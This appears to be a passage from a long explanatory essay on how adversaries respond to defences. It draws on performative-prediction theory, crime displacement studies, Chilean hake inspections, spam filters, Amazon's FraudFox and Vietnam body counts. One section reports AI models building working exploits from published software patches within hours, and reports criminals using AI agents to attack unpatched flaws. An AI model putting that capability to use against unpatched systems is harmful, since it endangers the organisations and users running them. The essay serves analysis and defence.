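Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards around its minimum by at least some amount γ. It must also be smooth, so that a change in the data alters the slope of the loss by at most β times the size of the change. Finally, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive: a change in the setting moves the data by at most ε times as much. The movement of the data is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance by which one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if

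ε < γ/β

The bank's example cannot meet the sensitivity condition. Even if the filter could take any value from 60% to 90%, any step above 70%, however small, would send all 1,000 attempts to the telephone, and no finite ε allows such a jump. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example that also fails the condition. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever under repeated retraining, although the best prediction is one half.

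A more gradual response brings back a stable point, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose the fraudsters' effort per call ranges evenly from £40 to £70, so that they switch one after another as the filter tightens from 60% to 90%. Let x be the number of percentage points above 60%, and let the cost of refused payments follow a smooth curve through the original three figures, (200x + 10x²)/3. The share of attempts that still use cards is 1 − x/30, and retraining on last month's data gives

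next x = 140 − 5x

within the limits of 0 and 30. The stable point is x = 23⅓, or a filter that blocks about 83%. But εβ/γ equals 5 here, so each round of retraining lands on the other side of the stable point and five times as far away. The filter soon hits its limits and alternates between 60% and 90% as before.

If the bank reached the stable point and stayed there, it would lose about £69,300 a month, more than the £62,500 average from alternating. The optimum with these fraudsters is 60%, where the bank would lose £40,000 a month. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces are never evidence against it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima lie close together when people respond only weakly to the model, but in the bank's case all the fraudsters can change their method.

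### Results from 2026 on stability and hardness

Finding a stable point can be very difficult even where one exists. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ exceeds 1, which makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium in general games where neither side moves first. Nobody knows an efficient method for that. The result holds even for a simple quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model, and the ratio need only be slightly above 1 if the solution has to be precise. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since a filter with only one can be solved with a line of algebra. The researchers also showed that, in strategic classification, it is hard to find a rule that no single small change would improve.

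Randomizing avoids much of this difficulty. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. They proved that any "no-regret" method yields such a mixture, however people respond. A no-regret method is one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, one such method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the case where retraining predicts 1, 0, 1, 0, the predictions then settle at one half, the optimum.

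The bank would do worse. Suppose it faces the original fraudsters, who all switch to the telephone above 70%, and its filter has a continuous dial and the smooth cost curve. Retraining on the full record brings the filter close to 70%, but in about 87% of months it sits just above that level and the fraudsters telephone. Losses average about £74,300 a month. No fixed setting would have done better on that record, yet a bank that had stayed at exactly 70% would have lost only £31,000 a month, because the fraudsters would not have switched and the record would have been different.

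With only three settings, the bank has no stable mixture. The mixture closest to stable uses 70% in one month out of five and 90% in the others, and a single fixed setting would still beat it by £3,200 a month on the same data. This agrees with *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), which shows that stable mixtures can fail to exist when the loss is not convex. For convex losses, the same paper greatly reduces the number of models an institution has to try before it finds a stable mixture. That matters because, as Farina and Perdomo note, a large platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

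Penalizing extreme settings can also calm the cycle. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers outcomes of the form αf* + βf, where f is the model's prediction and f* is something the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video. (This β measures the strength of the feedback and is not the smoothness constant above.) Retraining with a penalty of strength δ on large predictions converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make it converge even when feedback is strong. In the gradual version of the bank's example, β is −5. A penalty with δ = 5 would settle the filter at about 73%, with losses of about £51,000. That is less than the bank loses when the filter alternates, but £11,000 more than at the optimum.

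The optimum is also harder to recognize than a stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bank can check whether a setting is stable using only the data that setting produces, but to check whether it is optimal, the bank has to know how the data would change under every alternative. A bank that has tried only 60% and 90%, and lost £40,000 and £85,000, could easily conclude that it should never go above 60%. It would have to try 70%, or find out what a telephone scam earns, to learn that it could be losing only £31,000.

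## Adversaries who move to what is not counted

In the worked example, every fraudster knew what a telephone scam would pay and switched as soon as it paid more than card fraud. Real offenders are less well informed and vary more. When a defence improves, some carry on, some give up, and some move to whatever it doesn't cover.

A burglar who meets a new police patrol can work another street, come back after the patrol has gone home, choose a house with a weaker lock or take up shoplifting instead. These moves are displacement by place, time, victim and method. If the police judge the patrol by burglaries on its street during its shift, most of them look like success.

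How many offenders move depends partly on how well the alternative serves their purpose and how hard it is to switch. Someone who steals for money can get it in many ways, but a man who wants to hurt a particular neighbour has only one possible victim. Offenders also have to notice the defence and find something safer, and a short campaign may end before they do.

### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

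Airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors in January 1973. Over the next three years, hijackings fell steeply while other kinds of hostage-taking rose (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*).

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether the two changes were connected. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type. A study of hijackings alone would have found only the fall in hijackings. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each quarter's count of one type of attack from recent counts of every type. They then checked whether the counts departed from the predictions when a government introduced a new policy.

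The detectors reduced hijackings, but they increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and 1985, barricade missions fell in the long run, but assassinations rose and attackers went after American diplomats outside the compounds. An embassy security chief scored only on attacks inside the compound would have had a good record despite the attacks outside it.

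Hijacking and kidnapping are close substitutes for people who want ransom, the release of prisoners or wide publicity. But some hijackers of this period diverted American flights to Cuba to seek asylum, and a kidnapping would not have got them there. The detectors probably made some of these people give up.

Kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so replacing each hijacking with a kidnapping would have left more people dead or injured. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, airport metal detectors do seem to have raised casualties. The evidence for a switch is that the detectors arrived abruptly and that the counts of hijackings and other hostage-taking often moved in opposite directions. But there was no comparison group, and a new terrorist group that happened to favour kidnapping in 1973 would have produced much the same pattern.

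Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rise and fall together, so a defence against one can reduce another. The metal detectors, for instance, reduced both hijackings and attacks on diplomats.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

A randomized trial gives better evidence, because chance decides which places get the defence. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues ran one with the police of Rajasthan, India. The latest version of their paper, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (18 August 2024), combines a pilot at 40 police stations in 2010 with a main round at 183 stations in 2011.

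In the main round, 60 stations chosen at random carried on as before. Another 63 held all their checkpoints on the road where the local police chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers. The remaining 60 rotated their checkpoints at random among the chief's three best roads. Checks ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for two to three months. Drivers had rarely encountered such checks before. Surveyors spent 925 nights at the comparison stations and saw police running a checkpoint on seven of those nights.

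A chief who wanted to catch as many drunk drivers as possible would have chosen the fixed site, having ranked the other two roads as worse. But rotating checkpoints caught about 10% more drunk drivers than fixed ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Drivers had learned to avoid the fixed sites. Each additional check per week at a fixed site lowered the nightly catch there by about half a driver, when the average across all checkpoints was about 1.3. The catch at fixed sites also shrank over the weeks, while the catch at rotating sites hardly changed.

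When checkpoints catch fewer drunk drivers, the chief could conclude that people have stopped driving drunk, when they may only have changed roads. To find out which, the researchers used police reports of accidents and deaths across each station's whole area. The table gives the estimated changes compared with stations that held no checkpoints, over the campaign and the 90 days after it.

| | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
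|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | −8% | −35% |
| Night deaths | −22% | −36% |
| Daytime accidents | −2% | +6% |
| Daytime deaths | −18% | −7% |

Only the 35% fall in night accidents is clearly too large to be due to chance, while the 36% fall in night deaths is borderline. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents significantly more than fixed ones did. The trial was too small to distinguish their effects on deaths, so it doesn't prove that fixed checkpoints were useless.

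Two other figures from this trial circulate widely, a 17% fall in night accidents and a 25% fall in night deaths. The paper's abstract attributes them to rotating checkpoints, but its text and main results give them for all stations with checkpoints, fixed or rotating. J-PAL, a research network that runs policy trials, summarizes an earlier version of the paper in *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. That summary also gives the two figures for all stations with checkpoints, and reports falls of 29% and 30% for those with rotating ones.

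The rise in daytime accidents under rotating checkpoints may have come from drivers who shifted their drinking and driving to earlier in the day. Drivers near a fixed checkpoint could keep driving drunk at night by taking another route, but where the checkpoints moved around, no route reliably avoided them. The estimated rise was nearly 10% in the earlier version and is about 6% in the 2024 version, where the margin of error easily includes zero.

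In the week after the campaign, the researchers asked every station to hold one last checkpoint on its second-best road. Police at stations with rotating checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than police at the comparison stations. Police at stations with fixed checkpoints had not checked that road before, but they still caught 32% fewer. Drivers who had met police on the best road seem to have expected them on the second-best road too. However, the 32% estimate is imprecise, and only about 60% of stations held the final checkpoint.

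Drunk drivers at the fixed stations may have been on the third road if they were not on the second. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn to the trial's results. In the model, drivers initially expect police to be on the best road on 14.5% of nights during a crackdown, on the second on 11.9% and on the third on 6.2%. When police check only the best road, drunk drivers leave all three at first. Some soon try the third road again, meet no police and keep using it. Using this road inconveniences them little, and they need only a few trips to discover that it is unpoliced.

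The researchers also used the model to look for the best way to schedule 20 checkpoints over 120 days. If drivers are as inexperienced as those in Rajasthan, police should spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold only eight of them on the best road, which would cut drunk driving by 67%. If drivers already knew the police's habits, a 20-day burst with 90% of checkpoints on the best road would do better, because drivers would infer from a single encounter that a serious crackdown had begun. The remaining 10% would need to go to the other roads, or drivers would know that those roads were unguarded. Nobody has tested either plan on real roads.

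### Chip cards and remote fraud

A chip makes a payment card hard to copy, but it doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen card number into a website. In the United States, chip payments rose from 3% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 27% in 2016. Over the same period, fraud on in-person payments fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100, while fraud on remote payments rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents, according to a card-network survey by the Federal Reserve (2018). Counterfeit cards were the largest type of card fraud in 2015, but fraud with card numbers overtook them in 2016, at $3.46 billion against $2.62 billion. The Federal Reserve described the overall rate of card fraud as nearly flat.

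Because these are rates, the growth of online shopping alone can't explain the rise in remote fraud. Stolen data could explain part of it. The trade publication Digital Transactions, in *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*, attributed the growth of other kinds of fraud partly to chip cards and partly to earlier data breaches.

Britain adopted chips earlier, and UK Finance credits them for a decline in counterfeit fraud that began in 2008. Losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have yet to adopt chip and PIN, which is geographic displacement. Remote-purchase fraud cost £432.3 million in 2016 and £423.5 million in 2025, so there is no sign that counterfeiters replaced their lost income online in these years, though much of the switch could have happened before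 2016. The number of remote cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132.

Total card fraud as a share of card spending fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so any shift from one type of card fraud to another did not cancel the gains from better card security. But the ratio does not count thieves who abandoned card fraud altogether.

Figures for the European Economic Area are similarly mixed. In a joint report with the European Central Bank, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that strong customer authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, but fraud based on manipulating the payer was growing. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments.

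### What "fraud prevented" can show

British banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, according to UK Finance figures reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised fraud involves payments the account holder did not approve. UK Finance published a figure of £870 million for the first half of 2025, so by this measure the banks did about 7% worse.

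The banks probably didn't do worse. Losses to unauthorised fraud also fell, by 2% to £343.5 million, and the number of cases fell by 17%. If both prevented and successful fraud fell, thieves were attempting less of it. The banks stopped about 70% of the attempted value in both half-years. The comparison is rough because UK Finance sometimes revises its earlier figures.

The total for prevented fraud therefore depends on how much fraud thieves attempt as well as how good the filter is. If a filter deterred every attempt, the total would be zero. UK Finance interprets the 11% rise in prevented fraud in 2025 as another sign that attacks had increased.

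The total can also exaggerate what customers would have lost. Suppose a thief wants a £200 phone and tries five stolen cards that the bank refuses before a sixth works. If the bank counts each refusal, it will report £1,000 of fraud prevented and £200 lost, although the thief only wanted one phone.

Together with losses, the total does show what share of attempts the filter stops, which helps engineers compare versions. But it doesn't cover methods outside its scope, and the British total leaves out scams in which victims approve the payment themselves. Losses to those scams rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, pushing overall losses up 8% to £659.5 million. Attempts on the guarded channel seem to have fallen while losses on the other rose, so these figures fit displacement better than the 2025 figures, when attempted card fraud was still growing.

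Thieves also seem to have changed methods within authorised scams. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment meant for someone genuine, such as a solicitor, from those in which the victim intends to pay the fraudster, for example for a fake investment. Redirection made up more than half of losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Banks can now check whether the name on an account matches the intended payee, which can expose a redirected payment. The check is little help when the victim has the correct account name but doesn't realise that the payee is a fraudster.

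The refund rules may also be pushing fraud toward payments they don't cover. Which? notes that scams rose sharply in transfers within the same bank and in international transfers, both of which fall outside the mandatory reimbursement scheme. A bank that measured only its own losses would have less reason to guard those payments. The rise fits that explanation, but it could equally come from criminals who work internationally for other reasons.

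### When displacement is only partial

Suppose a defence stops N offences that would each have done harm h, and a share s of them turn into other offences that each do harm k. Before the cost of the defence itself, the principal saves

N(h − sk)

which is positive as long as s is less than h/k. If the new offences are as harmful as the old ones, the defence helps unless every offender moves. If they are twice as harmful, it helps only if fewer than half move.

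In Rajasthan, rotating checkpoints prevented about 11.6 night accidents per station in every 1,000 days. The daytime estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, they also added 5.5 accidents by day, which would leave about half of the benefit. Daytime deaths showed no rise. A net benefit was harder to achieve with metal detectors because kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings. The detectors reduced total casualties only if enough would-be hijackers gave up instead of turning to kidnapping.

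Research on hot-spot policing, which concentrates police on the few streets with the most crime, suggests that s is often small. Reviews frequently find that crime falls in nearby streets too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Banerjee and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. They cite a foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia (Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2011) as finding limited displacement. They also cite a study of drug markets in Jersey City (Weisburd and Green, 1995), where crime near the targeted areas fell relative to places farther away. Offenders who don't know where the patrols end may avoid the surrounding streets too, as drivers in Rajasthan avoided the second road.

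Blattman, Green, Ortega and Tobón found less encouraging results in Bogotá, where they assigned extra patrols to streets at random. Some property crime appeared to move to other streets, although Banerjee and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Violent crime moved little, probably because a fight outside a bar depends on who happens to be there, whereas a thief can find something to steal on the next street.

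Displacement can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose patrols drive ten robberies a month from one street to the next, and researchers use the second street for comparison. The patrolled street has ten fewer robberies and the other has ten more, so the patrols appear to have prevented 20 a month when they prevented none. If the robbers spread out over 50 streets, each street gets one extra robbery every five months, which nobody would notice. A count for the whole city would include them all, but normal variation in that count could easily hide ten robberies a month.

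## Adversaries who learn the defence

Some offenders respond to a better defence by working out how to get past it instead of moving elsewhere, and the defence itself helps them. When a bank refuses a stolen card, it stops a theft but also gives the thief a clue about what triggers the filter. A thief whose card fails at £500 and works at £400 will probably keep purchases small from then on. The bank can hardly avoid this, because it can't refuse a payment without the payer finding out.

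Enforcement deters adversaries by raising their estimate of the risk, but it also makes them more skilled. Researchers in Chile observed both effects in the sale of illegal fish.

### Illegal hake in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and badly overfished species, every September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, report a trial they ran with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. It covered 106 groups of stallholders, each rotating between street markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers picked 83 groups at random for inspections. Inspectors fined anyone they caught selling hake $200, about two weeks' earnings, and confiscated the fish.

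The inspections also varied at random. Some groups had visits on a fixed timetable, and others on days that changed from week to week. Some had one visit a week and others had two.

Inspectors' records could not show how much hake the vendors were hiding, so the researchers sent 29 "mystery shoppers" to ask for hake even where none was on display. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers didn't know which markets had inspections, and the inspectors didn't know there was a study.

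The shoppers found that some vendors hid their hake in coolers behind their price boards, while others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many of these vendors assured the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell it.

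Once inspections began, 7.2% of stalls in the inspected groups sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. Neither trick appeared in comparison markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. A few comparison vendors had used ice in the first week of the ban, but they stopped, apparently because they realised that inspectors weren't coming. The tricks spread in inspected areas. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake hid or "froze" it, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did.

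Inspections cut the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points compared with markets where nothing was done. This is a large effect, since about 43% of stalls in the comparison markets had been selling hake beforehand. When the researchers included hidden and "frozen" fish, the fall was only 13.0 points and could have been due to chance. A fisheries service that judged its inspectors by the hake on display would have overestimated their effect.

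The table gives the estimated effects on sales of any hake, along with what the fisheries service spent for each fish saved.

| | Change in share of stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| All inspections | −13.0 | $6.05 |
| Fixed timetable | −6.0 | $13.11 |
| Changing days | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 | $17.79 |
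| Consumer campaign | −13.1 | $4.98 |

### Why more inspections did less

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model of a vendor who gains v from selling hake and pays a fine Ω if caught. The vendor doesn't know the daily chance of a visit and estimates it from experience. After t − 1 days with Y visits, the estimate is

p = (α₀ + Y) / (α₀ + α₁ + t − 1)

where α₀ and α₁ represent what the vendor expected at the start. Selling openly brings an expected v − Ωp. Hiding the fish costs c and avoids the fine with probability g(Y), which grows with the number of past visits but never reaches 1. Selling hidden fish therefore brings

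v − Ωp(1 − g(Y)) − c

The vendor chooses whichever pays more, or stops selling hake if neither pays.

In the researchers' simulations, v averages 1, Ω is 18, c is 0.1 and g levels off at 0.7. With those values, a typical vendor with no skill at hiding stops selling once the estimated chance of a visit passes 5.6%, while one who has become as skilled as possible stops once it passes 16.7%.

The first few visits only deter, because the vendor still knows too little for hiding to be worthwhile. Later visits can backfire. By then the vendor expects inspectors, so one more visit barely changes p, but the vendor may learn from it that they never open the cooler at the back. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe each audit as a learning opportunity for the people being audited.

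More frequent visits speed up both processes. In a simulation of 30 periods, they reduce sales faster at first but do worse than infrequent visits between periods 12 and 24. After that they do better again, because the vendor has little left to learn and hiding never becomes foolproof. In the model, then, fewer inspections work better for a ban that ends while vendors are still learning, but not in general, and vendors presumably remember what they learned the following September.

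The trial's evidence on visit frequency is weak. Both frequencies had similar effects early in the month, and by the end the vendors visited more often were selling more hake, as the model predicts. But the overall gap between 7.0 and 16.2 points could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had not registered their tests of learning in advance.

The advantage of changing days is better established and has more to do with displacement than with skill. When inspectors kept to a fixed timetable, vendors could carry on at whichever market the inspectors never visited, much as drunk drivers in Rajasthan could use the road without a checkpoint.

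The consumer campaign lowered v, the value of a sale, but did not change the risk of a fine. The fisheries service posted letters to about 20,400 addresses, and at least 13,000 of the letters arrived. It also distributed 80,000 flyers and 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. The campaign reduced hake sales about as much as inspections did, and where it ran alone, the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" fish. Hiding fish from inspectors doesn't help sellers if customers are unwilling to ask for it.

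Combining the campaign with inspections brought little or no further reduction. The campaign cost less per fish saved than inspections as a whole, but slightly more than inspections held on varying days. The government still expanded the campaign the next year and ran similar ones for three other species. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think this was sensible, since vendors might have found more ways to evade the inspectors.

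### Spam filters and the cost of disguise

Computer scientists began to study contests like this formally with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assumed the data did not depend on the filter's behaviour. Methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the filter. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a paper with the same main title, calls their approach pioneering.

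The filter in their game scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in honest mail, and blocks a message if its total score is too high. The spammer can add innocent words or replace suspicious ones with synonyms. Each word added or replaced lowers the spammer's payoff by 1, and getting the message through raises it by 20. So the spammer looks for the fewest changes that would fool the filter and makes them if there are fewer than 20. The penalty for each change reflects the fact that a message with too many changes no longer sells anything.

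The filter can respond by working backwards. When a message x′ looks innocent, the filter asks which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

Here A(x) is the message the spammer sends in place of x, and it may be x itself. The filter blocks x′ if the total is high enough compared with the probability of x′ in honest mail.

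Dalvi and colleagues tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them honest and 481 spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer didn't disguise them, and all 481 when the spammer added words. The filter designed to account for the disguise missed 93. It did less well when the spammer used synonyms, missing 164 messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

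The disguises also helped the filter avoid blocking honest messages. The ordinary filter had blocked two, but the new filter blocked none when the spammer added words. A spammer who can easily disguise a message rarely sends it undisguised, so a message that looks openly like spam is more likely to be honest.

These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs, and on the spammer assuming that the filter is naive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers don't know a filter perfectly, and studied how attackers could learn about it.

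When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the contest, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once the spammer had added enough innocent words, those words became common in spam and the filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The bank's retrained filter alternated between 60% and 90% in much the same way in the worked model.

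### Fraud just below the line

Amazon has to deal with fraudsters who test its defences every day. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe the part of its fraud system that decides which orders to pass and which to send to human investigators. It combines several risk scores into one probability of fraud and passes the order if that probability is below

(c + f + vm) / (vd + vm + f)

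where v is the price, c the cost of an investigation, f the cost of annoying an honest customer, m the profit margin, and d the share of the price that Amazon loses to an undetected fraud. If an investigation cost $5, annoying a customer cost $10, the margin was 10% and the loss 90%, the system would pass a $50 order with up to a 33% chance of fraud but a $500 order only up to 13%.

Fraudsters can't see this line, but they can find it by trial and error, and Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to cluster just below it. Whenever Amazon learns whether an order was fraudulent, FraudFox adjusts how much it relies on each risk score. The anti-gaming step determines how much that order counts in the adjustment:

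weight = βe^(−αD)

D is the order's distance from the line, and α and β are settings that Amazon can tune. An order on the line gets weight β, and the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each unit of distance. FraudFox therefore learns most from the orders that look most like attempts to avoid detection.

Some weighting is necessary because the labels are unreliable. Some orders labelled as fraud were honest, others belong to a type of fraud that has died out, and there are far too many to sort by hand. FraudFox can also discount older evidence. The researchers tested this on artificial data by suddenly swapping a nearly perfect risk score with a nearly useless one, and the version that discounted old data recovered fastest.

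Butler and colleagues report lower losses since Amazon introduced FraudFox, but they don't test the anti-gaming step separately. They also count losses within one part of the fraud system, so their figures would not include fraud that moved elsewhere. Giving so much weight to orders near the line is a further risk, because if fraudsters can find the line, they can also choose which orders FraudFox learns most from.

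### Patches and the time to exploitation

A published fix, or patch, for a software security flaw protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers target everyone who hasn't. Anthropic's researchers say in Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* that "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug." A security team that counted only the flaws it fixed could therefore report good results while break-ins increased.

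Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates the average time between a patch and the first known use of the flaw in an attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) lists these averages as 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 average at about minus seven days, meaning attacks began on average about a week before the patch.

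Attackers who strike before a patch exists can't have learned from it, though a negative average is still alarming. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a patch existed, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Rapid7, another security company, measures from the day a flaw becomes public. In 2025 the median time until the US government listed a flaw as exploited fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Attackers may have used some of these flaws well before the government listed them.

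AI has sharply reduced the work of turning a patch into an exploit (a working means of attack). Kutscher did not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. The first took less than an hour, while users would have waited 18 days for the repaired version, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026). The model also built exploits from eight of 21 Windows patches. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours, whereas Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

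By October, a model that anyone could download had the same ability. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the model, GLM 5.3, for the research organisation Epoch AI. Using only published information, GLM 5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack.

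Criminals are using AI in this way too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from an investment firm, describes a campaign in which one person used AI agents to exploit two flaws four days after their disclosure. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in November Google found a criminal AI system built to work from published updates. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that most attackers still target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

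Keeping a patch secret until users can install it would help, but perhaps not enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, working from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. Organisations have also become slower to install patches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median delay has risen from 32 days the previous year.

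### When an arms race favours the defender

A defence can still help after adversaries learn to evade it, because evasion usually has drawbacks for them. Hake vendors who hid their fish could no longer display it to attract customers, and those who used ice had a product that customers like less. Fishermen who supplied inspected markets were 24 percentage points more likely than others to report earning less that September than the year before, so the inspections probably reduced the catch despite the evasion. In software, attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71, but that was only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

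Whether these costs are high enough depends on how much the defender must spend to impose them. Suppose thieves can take £10,000 a week from a bank's customers once they have beaten its filter, and that beating each new version costs them £20,000. If the bank releases a new version every two weeks, the thieves can't make a profit. If each version costs the bank £15,000, it spends £7,500 a week to prevent £10,000 of fraud. If AI then cuts the thieves' cost to £2,000, the bank would need to release a new version every 1.4 days to keep evasion unprofitable, which would cost it £75,000 a week.

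In this simple case, the bank can afford to deter the thieves only if a new version costs it less than evasion costs them. AI could restore the balance by reducing the bank's costs too. Anthropic argues similarly that powerful models will help software defenders more than attackers in the long run, because fixing flaws scales better than exploiting them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* accepts this but doubts that the transition will go well, because a fix still has to reach every machine after it is written. Evasion can also cost the thieves less than it appears to, because thieves who share a trick pay for it only once.

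To settle the question for a particular defence, the defender would need a measure of harm that the adversary doesn't know about, like the mystery shoppers' visits. It would also need to vary enforcement at random and keep measuring until the adversary has had time to learn, because a filter that stops 90% of fraud in its first week and 20% by its tenth may be worth less than one that stays at 50%. The defender would then have to find out what evasion costs and how many adversaries give up rather than pay, and weigh that against its own spending and the inconvenience to honest users.

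For patches, the time to exploitation gives the date of the first attack but not the number of victims, so researchers would also need to count break-ins before the patch is published, between its publication and its installation, and after installation. Ament and colleagues recommend that companies keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. If companies adopted this practice at different dates, researchers could compare them, as with banks that tighten their card controls, and check whether attacks on the unfixed flaws rose before the fixes were released.

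## Counterinsurgency metrics and the growth of the insurgency

Attacks on insurgents can add to their numbers, whereas thieves don't multiply by switching methods or learning to beat a filter. A score based only on the insurgents' losses leaves out the new recruits.

The American war in Vietnam is the best-known case. The United States wanted South Vietnam to have a stable noncommunist government that could survive without large American forces. That meant reaching the *crossover point*, where the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, lost more people through death and defection than they recruited. The US Army judged its progress partly by the *body count*, its tally of enemy dead. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) lists the Army's other favourite measures as days of large-unit operations, ammunition fired and the ratio of American to enemy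 deaths. The Air Force counted flights and tons of bombs.

The body count was often false. Troops had a reason to report dead civilians as guerrillas, as Colombian soldiers did decades later. In a 1970 internal report, the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that the count encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement.

Even an honest count would have covered only part of the crossover sum. Suppose that, without any American attacks, the Viet Cong would gain 1,000 recruits a month and lose 200 defectors. Let K be the number of guerrillas the Americans kill each month, and let r be the number of people who join because of each death, minus those it frightens into leaving. The number of guerrillas then changes each month by

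1,000 − 200 + rK − K = 800 − (1 − r)K

The body count rises with every guerrilla killed, but whether the insurgency shrinks depends on how many recruits each death brings in (r). If r is 0, the Americans pass the crossover point by killing more than 800 guerrillas a month. If r is 0.5, they have to kill more than 1,600. If r is 1, no number of deaths is enough, and if r is above 1, each extra death makes the insurgency grow faster.

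Civilian deaths raise the body count needed to reach the crossover point. If a third of the dead are civilians, and each death, civilian or guerrilla, brings in half a recruit, then every six deaths remove four guerrillas and add three. The body count would then have to pass 4,800 a month.

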